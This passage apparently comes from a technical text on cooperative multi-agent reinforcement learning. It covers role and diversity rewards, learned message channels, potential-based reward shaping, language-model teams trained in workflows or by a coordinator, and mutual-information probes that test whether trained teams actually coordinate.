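Giving each agent a fixed number also encourages conventions such as "robot 1 takes the left door". Jha and colleagues avoided these conventions by using random names. They also prescribed no roles, and they needed demonstrations to get their agents to split up in the maze.

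Observations can also break the symmetry, because two robots standing in different places receive different inputs. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, compared teams that shared one network with teams that had a separate network for each agent. The advantage of separate networks disappeared as the agents sensed more of each other.

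### Roles, diversity rewards and when they help

Some methods make agents learn distinct roles. In ROMA, which Tonghan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, each agent computes its role, a short list of numbers, from what it observes. The role determines part of the agent's policy, so agents can specialise while sharing what they learn with others in similar roles.

Other methods reward agents for being different from one another. In 2021, Jiechuan Jiang and Zongqing Lu proposed training a classifier to guess which agent produced an observation. Each agent earns a bonus equal to the probability the classifier assigns to it. In a team of four, an agent the classifier cannot tell apart from the others earns 0.25, and one it recognises with 90% confidence earns 0.9.

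Such a bonus rewards agents for behaving differently whether or not the task needs it. If two agents have to push the same heavy box, the bonus still rewards them for standing in different places. Amir and colleagues therefore asked which joint rewards favour different behaviours.

In the model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. The agents' efforts on a task determine its score, and the task scores determine the joint reward. The gain from diversity is the best reward the team can earn when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can earn when they must all divide it the same way. The table shows this calculation for two agents and two goals.

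| What the team has to do | A goal's score | Joint reward | Best with identical agents | Best with different agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover both goals, with one agent enough for each | The highest effort on it | The lower of the two scores | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cover as many goals as possible | The highest effort on it | The average score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Go to the same goal together | The lowest effort on it | The higher of the two scores | 1 | 1 |
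| Spread the total effort over both goals | The average effort on it | The lower of the two scores | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whether diversity helps depends on the shape of the task score. A score is *Schur-convex* if it rises when the same total effort is concentrated in fewer agents, and *Schur-concave* if it rises when the agents spread the effort more evenly. Amir and colleagues proved that diversity brings no gain if every task score is Schur-concave. If every task score is strictly Schur-convex and the joint reward increases with each score, diversity brings a gain unless the best plan shared by all agents is to work on a single task.

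Whether agents can split their effort also matters. Identical agents do well in the last row of the table because each can give half its effort to each goal. If every agent had to choose one goal, identical agents would leave the other uncovered and earn 0, while different agents would still earn 0.5.

In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, trained teams reproduced the predicted gains exactly. In simulated navigation and tag, the gains differed in size but appeared only for the reward functions where the theory predicted them. For some rewards in the navigation task, teams with separate networks did worse than teams with a shared one, plausibly because each separate network has less data to learn from. The proofs cover a single simultaneous choice of efforts, and Amir and colleagues leave open how changes in the world over time affect the result.

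This suggests checking whether the reward favours specialists before adding roles or a diversity bonus. If it doesn't, these additions can't help and may do harm.

### Trainable message channels

A message channel does not help until the agents learn to use it. In the two-lever problem, agent 1 gains nothing by making the message informative if agent 2 ignores it, and agent 2 gains nothing by reading a message that carries no information. Neither agent can improve the result alone, so the team can stay at 0.5 indefinitely.

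DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses centralised training to escape this trap. It would work as follows for the lever problem.

1. Agent 1's network outputs a real number as its message. The algorithm adds noise and squashes the result to a value between 0 and 1.
2. Agent 2's network receives this value together with agent 2's own observation and estimates the value of each lever.
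3. The algorithm compares the estimates with the reward and calculates how agent 2's error would change if the message were slightly higher or lower.
4. It passes this information back through the channel and adjusts agent 1's weights to make the message more useful.
5. After training, agent 1 sends a single bit, 1 if its output is positive and 0 otherwise.

The noise in training pushes the outputs towards the extremes, so reducing the message to one bit loses little information. Foerster and colleagues compared DIAL with a method that treats messages as ordinary actions and learns their value from the reward alone. They tested both on a riddle in which prisoners can signal only through a light switch. With three prisoners, both methods solved the riddle, and DIAL learned faster. Weight sharing sped up both.

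CommNet, which Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues published in the same year, lets agents exchange unrestricted lists of numbers. In each round, every agent receives the average of the others' internal states and updates its own. In one test, each game draws five agents from a pool of 500, and each agent pulls one of five levers. The reward is the share of levers that at least one agent pulls. The agents know only their own number in the pool, so without messages they cannot break the symmetry and work out who should take which lever. Teams without communication scored 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.67 that random pulling would give, and CommNet teams scored 0.94.

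Averaging gives every sender's message the same weight, whereas TarMAC (2019) lets each receiver weight messages by their relevance to its current situation. All of these methods still need the communication channel after training, and CommNet needs every agent's internal state at every step. A team that depends on the channel fails if the network fails, which matters for the warehouse fleet with an unreliable connection.

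Language models start out with a shared language, so their designers concentrate on when to speak and what to say. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* separately rewards sharing information, requesting it, and the answer an agent would give privately at that point. Early in training, the models rarely asked useful questions, so when an evaluator judged that a request would be the best move, the researchers added a few example requests for the model to imitate. The rewards and examples specify much of how the agents should talk, so the resulting collaboration is largely designed.

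### Shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged

Bonuses for intermediate steps can teach the wrong lesson, as the cooks who delivered hundreds of invalid soups showed. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a type of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which measures how promising the state is. When the world moves from s to s′, the bonus is

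F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the learner's discount factor. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of the run, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agents cannot influence the starting state, so the bonus shifts the expected return of every joint policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The argument does not depend on what the agents observe, so it also holds for teams acting on partial views. The potential can even depend on the true state, because the potential is used only during training. Agents may have different potentials, because each agent's return then shifts by its own constant.

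In the cooking game, the standard bonuses give a cook 8 every time it cooks a single onion and picks up the soup. If the bonuses instead come from a potential of 3 for each onion in a pot, with γ equal to 1, adding the onion earns 3 and removing the soup loses 3, so repeating the cycle earns no bonus overall. Ng and colleagues also proved that, for single agents, any bonus that does not have this form might change the best policy if the designer knows nothing about the task's rewards and dynamics.

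The guarantee does not cover which policy the agents will learn. A team in the Climb Game may still settle for a reward of 5, because shaping does not change which pairs of actions are equilibria. For Q-learning with a table of values, Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the table at the potentials instead of at 0, so shaping helps by directing early exploration.

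Designers often use bonuses without this property because they are easier to write. For example, some designers penalise two agents for choosing the same target, which discourages clashes directly but changes what the team is trying to maximise.

### Bonuses for exploring together

Shaping requires some idea of what progress looks like. Without one, designers can reward agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. Exploration is harder in teams because earning the task reward may require several agents to be in the right place at once. If five rovers must observe a site together, and each is there 10% of the time by chance, all five will be there on average once in 100,000 tries.

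*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) compares a bonus for individual novelty with CCL, a bonus based on the team's joint situation.

1. A fixed random network compresses each agent's observation to four numbers, and the algorithm joins these into one record of the team's situation.
2. For each agent, the algorithm makes a second record in which that agent's observation is the one from the previous step.
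3. It finds how far each record is from similar ones in memory and takes the larger distance as a common radius.
4. Within this radius, it counts how many of the agent's own past observations resemble the new one and how many resemble the previous one.
5. It turns the two counts into a bonus.

The text describes a bonus for observations that fit the teammates' observations, but the algorithm reverses the sign of the score before using it. As implemented, the agent earns more when its new observation is rarer than its previous one. The bonus is about 1.64 when the new observation has 2 similar past observations and the previous one has 10, and 0.21 when those counts are swapped. An agent that has not moved earns 0.69. The team's situation affects the bonus mainly through the radius.

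In the rover task, teams received a reward only at the end of an episode. With two sites to observe, teams with the individual bonus did moderately well and CCL teams did better. With a single site that required every rover, the individual bonus failed, but CCL still led to high rewards. Adding a little individual novelty to CCL helped further, although less in the harder setting.

Part of this success may come from how Aydeniz and colleagues set the bonus in the rover task. They multiplied it by a site's value whenever a rover came within range, which gave the agents some information about where to go. CCL also beat the individual bonus in three other tasks without this multiplier. The experiments did not include a team without a bonus, so they do not measure how much exploration bonuses improve on a joint reward alone.

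### Rewards written by a language model

In *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), a language model writes the shaping reward as a program. The model, GPT-6.1 Sol, can read the game's source code, examine records of earlier training and write its own analyses. It can also test a draft by training a team with it, up to twice per candidate. The search produces six candidates over three rounds, and a fixed rule picks the one that most improves the task score on three development scenarios. Urgun then freezes the program and uses it to train new teams on scenarios the model did not see during the search. All teams learn with MAPPO.

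| Held-out scenario | Game's default shaping | GARDEN |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, Forced Coordination | 100 | 158.2 |
| Overcooked, Counter Circuit | 100 | 152.5 |
| Combat, 10 marines against 11 | 27.3% won | 96.1% won |
| Combat, 10 random units a side | 74.6% won | 83.6% won |

The Overcooked figures are task returns as a percentage of the default's, averaged over ten training runs.

Two examples from the development phase show how the model improved the rewards. In one kitchen, it found that teams trained on the default reward had left the second pot empty in all eight recorded games. It wrote a reward that took account of which ingredients were needed and split some of the credit between the cooks. In its recorded games, the new team used both pots, and average deliveries rose from nine to twelve. In a battle of five marines against six, the team trained on the model's first draft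 won 22 of 256 games. After examining the combat records, the model removed a penalty on each marine's own death, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised several other terms. The next team won 238 games. Both new rewards included credit for joint results, but each revision changed several things at once, so the examples do not isolate the effect of sharing rewards.

Urgun also used the two combat scenarios to test how much the model's freedom to investigate contributed. The average win rate was 51.0% with the default, 84.2% when the model received only standard training statistics, and 89.9% with the full method. Most of the gain therefore came from having a capable model write and test rewards at all. The full method's extra 5.7 points took 155 model calls instead of 18, and could be due to luck in the search, since Urgun ran each search only once.

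The default reward is also a somewhat weak baseline in Overcooked, because the game library's reference settings phase out the shaping during training, while Urgun kept it constant for both rewards. GARDEN's programs do not have to be potential-based, so they may not preserve the best joint policies, but selecting candidates only by task score guards against the worst failures.

### Fixed workflows trained with reinforcement learning

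The most common structure in teams of language models is a workflow that assigns each agent a job and a turn to respond. The designer can leave the models as they are or train them inside the workflow, as *Stronger Together* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does with two-agent workflows. For coding, a tester writes tests and a coder writes the program. For mathematics, one agent reasons and the other uses a calculator or Python. For puzzles, a planner proposes actions and an executor runs tools.

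AT-GRPO modifies GRPO, which works by comparing several answers to the same prompt. After the first turn, separate attempts have different conversation histories, so at every turn AT-GRPO samples four messages from the same agent in the same context, scores them against each other, and continues the conversation from the best one. Each message receives a team reward plus a reward for the agent's own job.

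If training continues from the best of several candidate messages, later agents receive better messages than they will get in use. If an agent's messages are good half the time, the best of four is good 94% of the time. The system in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* avoids this mismatch by continuing from a randomly chosen candidate.

The individual rewards can also lead to shortcuts. The tester earns its own reward when a known correct program passes its tests, so it can always earn it by writing tests that every program passes. Only the team reward, which depends on the quality of the coder's program, encourages tests that catch errors.

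The table gives success rates in percent for teams built on Qwen3-8B.

| Task | One agent, trained | Workflow, untrained | Workflow, trained with one shared network | Workflow, trained with a network per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 14.0 | 16.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Path planning | 47.0 | 71.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| APPS (coding) | 37.0 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 25.7 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
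| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 18.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 54.8 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

In Sokoban, nearly all the gain came from training, while on APPS most of it came from the workflow. For coding and mathematics, the comparison with a single agent is uneven because that agent had one turn and the team had up to four.

Zhao and colleagues ran an ablation on path planning with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Two agents trained separately and then combined succeeded 16% of the time, while two agents trained together succeeded 96% of the time. When the researchers swapped the jointly trained networks, so that each did the other's job, success fell to 6%, which shows that the networks had specialised. Separate networks were not needed to reach 96%, however, because agents that shared one network and were told their roles in the prompt did equally well.

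They conclude that separate networks suit coding, where the roles differ sharply, and that a shared network can be better for mathematics, where the roles overlap. The coding results support this: with the smaller model, separate networks scored an average of 2.4 points higher across the three benchmarks. The mathematics results are less consistent. Sharing was 4.4 points better on OlympiadBench with the smaller model, but with the larger one, separate networks were ahead on both AIME tests and level on OlympiadBench.

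A workflow also has to beat the simpler option of asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. *MARTI* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on three mathematics benchmarks, with the same number of model answers for each method. These are the average scores for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 16.0 | 28.7 |
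| Majority vote of four answers | 20.4 | 30.0 |
| Debate between two agents over two rounds | 19.5 | 32.1 |
| Three agents answer, a fourth combines the answers | 20.2 | 31.0 |

Before training, neither workflow beat the vote. After training, both did, by 1 to 2 points.

This advantage seems to depend on shaping. In the debate, each agent earns a reward R of 1 if its own answer is correct and 0 if not, so there is no joint reward. Shaping adds α(R − Q) to R, where Q is the agent's average reward in earlier rounds and α is a weight. With α at 0.5, an agent that corrects a wrong answer earns 1.5, one that repeats a right answer earns 1, and one that abandons a right answer earns −0.5. With Qwen2.5-3B, the trained debate scored 45.6 with shaping. Without it, the debate scored 36.6, which was worse than the 40.5 from a majority vote of four answers by a trained single agent.

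The shaping term is not potential-based, because the first answer affects the later bonus. If training also credits a first answer with later rewards, an agent could earn 1 + α by answering wrongly and then correctly, but only 2 by answering correctly both times. A weight α above 1 would then reward agents for answering wrongly first.

### A trained coordinator

In a fixed workflow, the designer decides how many agents there are and what each does. The alternative is to train one agent to make these decisions. The announcement of Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026, describes such a method, PARL (parallel-agent reinforcement learning). A coordinator splits a task into subtasks and creates up to 100 sub-agents to work on them in parallel. Only the coordinator learns. The sub-agents are frozen copies, so they are a fixed part of its environment.

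If the only reward is for completing the task, the coordinator tends to do everything itself, a failure that Kimi calls *serial collapse*. Delegating well takes practice, and early attempts at it often go worse than working alone, much as in the matrix games where agents avoid the joint action that pays best. PARL therefore adds two terms to the task reward:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf.

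The first term rewards creating sub-agents, the second rewards the share of sub-agents that finish their subtasks, and the third is the quality of the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

The first term alone would encourage a different failure, *spurious parallelism*, in which the coordinator creates many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the work. Suppose that each sub-agent adds 0.02 to the reward and a correct answer adds 1. A coordinator that can answer a question alone would receive a reward of 1, or 2 if it also created 50 sub-agents and ignored their work. On a question it cannot answer, it would still receive 1 for creating the 50 sub-agents, as much as for a correct answer.

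The completion term stops the coordinator from assigning impossible or half-formed jobs, but not trivial ones, since a sub-agent asked only to restate the question will finish every time. Shrinking both weights eventually removes the incentive to assign trivial jobs, because idle sub-agents then earn nothing. The coordinator could still keep assigning them, since the task reward penalises this only if the extra sub-agents make the answer worse.

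PARL also measures time in a way that favours parallel work. It counts *critical steps*, which are the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If three subtasks take 10, 12 and 20 steps and the coordinator needs 2 steps per stage to hand out work, running them in parallel takes 22 critical steps and running them one after another takes 48. Adding a useless fourth sub-agent that runs for 5 steps to the parallel stage leaves the count at 22, so this measure does not penalise it either.

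During training, accuracy and the number of parallel sub-agents rose together. On broad search tasks, the trained system needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach the same performance. The announcement includes no comparison with a coordinator trained without the two bonuses, so we cannot tell from it how much they contributed. Moonshot has since scaled up the approach, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a K2.6 coordinator that directs up to 300 sub-agents through as many as 4,000 steps.

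Outside tests suggest that running many sub-agents and using them well are separate skills. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many sub-agents each model ran at once and how much faster the work finished than if they had run one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. A leftover tendency to run sub-agents in parallel could explain this pattern, but so could uneven subtasks, where the whole job waits for one slow sub-agent.

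*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists four decisions a coordinator makes besides creating sub-agents: whom to give the work to, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. Among 84 works up to May 2026, the survey found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop.

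## Tests of whether trained teams coordinate

An ablation can show that a role or a message channel raises a team's score, but not whether the agents respond to one another, because a team whose agents all follow fixed routines can also score well. To test whether they do, researchers remove the agents' observations, replace some agents with ones the others haven't trained with, or measure how much one agent's actions depend on another's.

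### Battles won without looking

For years, researchers compared cooperative methods mainly on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) examined how demanding SMAC's battles are by training teams whose agents received only their own number and the current time step. Such teams learn *open-loop* policies, in which actions don't depend on what happens in the battle.

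On several maps, open-loop MAPPO teams, which acted without observations, won about as often as teams that had them. On others, such as 8 marines against 9, observations helped a great deal, but the open-loop teams still won often. MAPPO, QMIX or both learned a good open-loop policy on all but four of SMAC's 14 maps.

This is possible because each SMAC map starts every battle with the same units in nearly the same places, and little in the battle is random. If battles were fully predictable, an agent would see the same thing at step 20 of every battle, so the step number would be as useful to it as its observations. Decentralised control would also stop being difficult, since every agent would know from the step number what its teammates were seeing and doing.

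At every step, however, the open-loop agents received a list of available actions, which included attacking an enemy only when that enemy was in range. An agent that always prefers to attack will therefore start shooting at the right moment without observing anything else. Ellis and colleagues removed this list from one of their later tests, partly because they believed it encouraged this habit. The open-loop result shows that many SMAC maps require very little observation, but not that they require none.

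In a second test, they trained a network to predict the joint values of an already trained QMIX team with all the observations and state features blanked out. The error was about 5–10% of the average value for most of a battle and about 15% at its peak. This is weaker evidence, because choosing an action depends on small differences between values. If the best joint action is worth 10 and the next best 9.8, a 5% prediction error is larger than the difference between them.

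### Randomised battles

Ellis and colleagues then built SMACv2, which randomises unit types and starting positions in every battle and gives each unit type its true sight range and nearly its true attack range. Open-loop teams failed on every map, including those where QMIX and MAPPO often won. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so the centralised critic again added little.

SMACv2 requires agents to use their observations, but not necessarily to cooperate. Even an agent that shoots at the nearest enemy and ignores its teammates needs its observations. Under a stricter requirement, which Ellis and colleagues call *meaningful partial observability*, one agent must see something that matters for a teammate's choice and that the teammate neither knows nor can work out. The two-lever problem has this property, since only agent 1 sees which lever is live. SMAC mostly lacks it, because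 units fight close together and can see further than they can shoot.

Ellis and colleagues tested coordination in battles of six units against five. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it. One random draw per teammate decides whether that teammate can ever see the enemy, with probability p that it can. The agents have no message channel, so they can share what they know only through how they move and fight. Trained teams came close to solving some of the battles with p = 1, but they struggled to reach even modest win rates with p = 0 and did little better with p = 0.5.

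Some of the gap between p = 1 and p = 0 is unavoidable, just as no amount of training can raise the two-lever team above 0.5 without a message. The whole gap therefore can't be attributed to a failure to communicate. The size of the avoidable part is unknown because nobody has computed the best possible win rate at p = 0.

### Partners that follow their own cycle

In the prediction game of Tessera and colleagues, described at the start, four agents earn a joint reward for guessing one another's actions. Sighted agents observe their two neighbours' last actions, and blind agents observe nothing, not even their own last actions. A blind agent without memory has the same input at every step, so the others can predict it reliably only if it picks the same action nearly every time.

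| Agents | Score with training partners | Score after two fixed-policy partners replace two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sight and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Sight, no memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, no memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The drop of about half may overstate how much worse the two remaining agents played. The fixed partners' guesses also count towards the reward, and Tessera and colleagues describe how those partners act but not how they guess. If the partners guess badly, the score falls however well the other two agents play. The comparison between rows avoids this problem. With the new partners, agents with both sight and memory did about as well as agents with neither, so they were not using what they saw to predict what their partners would do.

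The fixed partners would have been easy to predict. Each one cycles through the actions, repeating each for a set number of steps. With four actions and three repeats, one partner might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. An agent that sees only the last action can guess that the partner will repeat it and be right two times in three. An agent that also remembers how many times in a row the partner has played that action can predict when it will switch.

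Tessera and colleagues trained agents from scratch alongside such partners. Agents with sight and memory learned the cycles, and sighted agents without memory did worse. The test does not cover mutual adaptation, because the fixed partners never react to the learning agents.

### Coupled actions without influence

Swapping partners shows that a team relies on a convention, but it reveals little about how the agents depend on each other while the team is intact. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, measured this dependence using *mutual information*, I(X; Y), the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The conditional version, I(X; Y given Z), is the average reduction when Z is already known.

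Two agents' moves can have high mutual information even when neither agent influences the other. Suppose two agents step left, right, left, right in time with each other, but neither sees the other and each just keeps count. An observer who knows agent 1's move can predict agent 2's with certainty, while one who doesn't has only an even chance of guessing it. The mutual information between their moves is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common actions. Yet if somebody stopped agent 1, agent 2 would carry on as before.

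Suppose agent 1 picks one of two moves at random and agent 2 copies agent 1's previous move. Their moves at the same moment are unrelated, so the mutual information between them is 0. But agent 1's last move determines agent 2's next one, and agent 2's own past does not help predict it, so agent 1's past provides 1 bit of information about agent 2's next move.

Tessera and colleagues have separate probes for these two cases, and others for memory and private information. In the table, A is an action, O is a current observation and H is an agent's history.

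| Probe | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Memory gap | How much more a team earns with memory | J(with memory) − J(without memory), where J is the average return |
| Observation use | How far an agent's observation predicts its action | I(Oᵢ; Aᵢ) |
| History use | What an agent's history adds to its observation | I(Hᵢ; Aᵢ given Oᵢ) |
| Private information | What agent i knows about agent j's action beyond what j knows | I(Hᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ given Hⱼ, Oⱼ) |
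| Same-moment coupling | How far simultaneous actions go together beyond what both agents see | I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ given Oᵢ, Oⱼ) |
| Influence over time | How far agent i's past predicts agent j's next action beyond j's own past | Average over all steps of I(Hᵢ; Aⱼ given Hⱼ), with histories up to the previous step |

Dividing each mutual information by its largest possible value, the uncertainty in the action, gives a score between 0 and 1. The alternating agents score 1 on same-moment coupling and 0 on influence over time, and the copying agent's team scores the reverse.

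Mutual information estimated from limited data is rarely exactly 0, even when the agents' actions are unrelated. Suppose two agents each go left twice and right twice over four steps, in random order. Their sequences are identical or exactly opposite in a third of cases, which gives an estimate of 1 bit. In the remaining cases the estimate is 0, so the average is a third of a bit even though the agents act independently.

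To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions separately within every episode and recalculated the probes. Shuffling preserves how often each agent takes each action but removes any link with the other agents, the observations or the past. A property counts as present if its probe value is higher on the real data than the average on the shuffled data.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

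Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without memory, on 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks, with ten runs per version. They counted memory as useful only if it gave a statistically significant gain in return and the history-use probe beat its shuffled baseline.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helped | Private information | Same-moment coupling | Influence over time |
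|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (particles on a plane) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, fixed battles modelled on SMAC | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, randomised battles modelled on SMACv2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (several agents move one robot body) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game of hints) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, original version | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2, with hidden information | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
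| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

The history-use probe beat its baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised the return in only 16. In many scenarios, then, the agents' past affected their actions without improving the team's return. In MaBrax, where current joint angles and speeds provide most of the information needed to control a limb, memory helped in one of five scenarios. Tessera and colleagues found in their earlier paper that agents with no observations, not even the time step, earned substantial returns with some of these robot bodies.

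The agents' simultaneous actions were coupled in all five layouts of the original Overcooked, but influence over time appeared in only two. This pattern resembles that of the alternating agents and is consistent with rigid habits about where each agent stands. Ten other scenarios showed influence over time without coupling. One of them was Hanabi, where players take turns and so have no simultaneous choices to couple.

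For MAPPO on MPE, the results depended heavily on the task. In one task, a speaker that cannot move sees the goal and sends messages to a listener through a three-value channel. The influence probe was highest here, at more than 0.15. In another, agents have to spread out over several landmarks without messages, and history use and private information were highest. In a third, each agent sees the other's goal and can report it at every step through a wide channel, and history use was only about 0.06.

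#### How far to trust the probes

The true value of the private-information probe is 0 for every team in the audit, because under decentralised execution agent j's action depends only on its own history, observation and random choices. Once an observer knows agent j's history and observation, nothing agent i knows can improve the prediction of j's action. The 26 positive results must therefore come from the estimation. Histories are long, so Tessera and colleagues replaced them with the network's internal memory or the last few steps, and their estimator cannot extract everything from such data. It can recover some of what it misses from agent i's data. Shuffling does not correct for this, because it also breaks the link between agent j's actions and j's own data.

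The probe gave a positive result in one of five layouts in the original Overcooked, which hides nothing from either cook, and in nine of eleven in Overcooked V2, which hides information by design. Tessera and colleagues take this as validation of the probe. A more cautious reading is that the probe roughly indicates how different the agents' information is, without showing that any of it passes between them.

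The same argument applies to the coupling probe when agents have no memory. Their simultaneous actions are independent given both current observations, so any positive value from the probe is an estimation error. Coupling can be real for agents with memory, such as two agents that keep count.

The threshold for passing is also low. A scenario counts as positive if any agent under any of the four training versions scores above the average of the shuffled data. A pure-noise estimate would do so about half the time, and at least one of four independent pure-noise estimates would do so 94% of the time. Thirteen scenarios still failed the coupling test, so noise can't explain everything, but the evidence that a property is absent is stronger than the evidence that one is present.

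Apparent influence over time can also come from a common cause. If agent 1 hears a bell one step before agent 2, agent 1's reaction predicts agent 2's even if agent 2 ignores agent 1. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that the probes measure statistical dependence, not causation. Testing for causation requires an intervention, such as changing agent 1's action and checking whether agent 2 responds.

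The results of each test describe the particular trained teams tested. If a team without memory does as well as the best known team, the task doesn't need memory at that level of play. But if memory fails to help a weak team, memory may still be useful in the task. In Hanabi, IPPO and MAPPO could not make good use of memory, but this may be due more to the two methods than to the game.

A positive result also does not show what a task requires, since agents may depend on each other even when they could do equally well independently. For example, memory helped on all nine fixed SMAX maps, but a network with memory can count steps, and in SMAC the step number alone was often enough to win. Some of the gain may therefore come from counting steps rather than from keeping track of teammates.

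### A shared habit that looks like teamwork

In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembles the case of the alternating agents. They trained two predators to catch two prey on a grid, using Q-learning with a table of values. A single predator can capture prey, so the task allows teamwork without requiring it.

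On the larger, eight-by-eight grid, in more than half of the situations they met, the agents had never tried the action they rated highest. All values started at 0 and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked best and tied with one another. Some predators broke ties at random, while others took the first listed action, a move to the right. Predators that shared the second rule tended to move in the same direction, and their moves depended more on each other in all 12 combinations of learning method and setting. Yet they caught prey together no more often than random predators and gained nothing from hunting as a pair.

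To measure that gain, Atif and colleagues compared each pair's captures with those its members made separately, each with a random partner. Suppose two random predators make 2 captures in 100 steps, the first trained predator and a random partner make 5, and the second trained predator and a random partner make 6. The trained predators add 3 and 4 captures to the baseline of 2, so together they would make about 9 if they ignored each other. The pair gains from working together only if it makes more than that.

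On the smaller, five-by-five grid, trained predators were together at a capture more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations. However, they flanked the prey less often in 21, mostly arriving from the same side, and the team did better than its parts in only two. Neither advantage remained when the agents always took their best move. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would behave this way without cooperating.

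Predators that learned a joint table coordinated no more than independent learners. In most tests, each predator chose its own move by averaging the joint table over its partner's possible actions. When the prey were faster and had unlimited stamina, predators caught them in 40.8 steps by averaging and 23.7 steps by both taking the best joint action. The table contained a better plan, but the predators could carry it out only if they chose together. On the larger grid, where the team had rarely tried its best joint action, the predators took longer to catch the prey when they chose this way.

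Atif and colleagues wrote down their predictions before measuring coordination, and several were wrong. They expected predators to cooperate more when the prey were faster, but that was when the predators caught prey together least often. The experiment is small. Predators acting randomly also often end up on opposite sides of a prey, so the flanking measure may miss some real teamwork.

### Equal returns, different teamwork

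Probes based on mutual information apply to any task but are hard to interpret. Researchers can instead count events that are meaningful in a particular task. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) counts cases where one player's action creates a condition that the other player's later action needs. In a cooking task, if one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the second action depends on the first. The event counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks do not merely pass it back and forth.

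They applied this measure to Overcooked teams that paired trained agents with humans, and found that teams could earn high rewards with few such events. In Forced Coordination, the cooks cannot make soup without passing items to each other, but in Counter Circuit each cook can make soup alone, so a low count there may mean that the cooks divided the work sensibly. It points to a failure only where one player offers help that the other doesn't use, or where passing would be faster.

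In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) compared nine learning methods in a simulated task where agents choose jobs scattered over a map, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same job, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a time step. A *conflict* is a job that more than one agent chose, and *forced idle* is the number of agents that lost out. If five agents choose jobs A, A, A, B and C, there is one conflict and two agents are forced to idle.

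Of the 276 pairs of methods compared across nine configurations, 121 had average returns within 1% of each other. In 38 of these pairs, one method had at least twice as much forced idling as the other, and in 31, one had at least twice as many conflicts. In the smallest configuration, for example, IPPO earned 214.86 and FDQN, which controls all the agents centrally, earned 214.97, but FDQN had 0.156 conflicts per decision point and IPPO had 0.040.

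These differences are partly due to the task's rewards. An agent that loses a job wastes one step and receives a penalty of 1, while completing a job earns around 30 or more. A team can therefore make many duplicate choices before its return drops noticeably. In a task where clashes are more serious, as when two robots collide, the same habits would produce very different returns.

Cardei and colleagues also tested whether the agents clashed only because nothing in the reward discouraged it. They retrained three methods with five agents and 12 jobs, subtracting 1 from the training reward for every agent that lost a conflict, and compared returns calculated without this penalty.

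| Method | Change in conflict rate | Conflict rate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FDQN | −22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | −11.7% | 0.124 |
| Independent Q-learning | −3.8% | 0.233 |

The task return changed by less than 0.4% for every method. The penalty helped the centrally controlled method most and the independent learners least, and large differences between methods remained. A plausible reason is that agents choose simultaneously, so an agent that learns by itself can avoid a clash only by predicting what the others will pick. The penalty gives agents a stronger incentive to avoid clashes but doesn't make the others' choices easier to predict.

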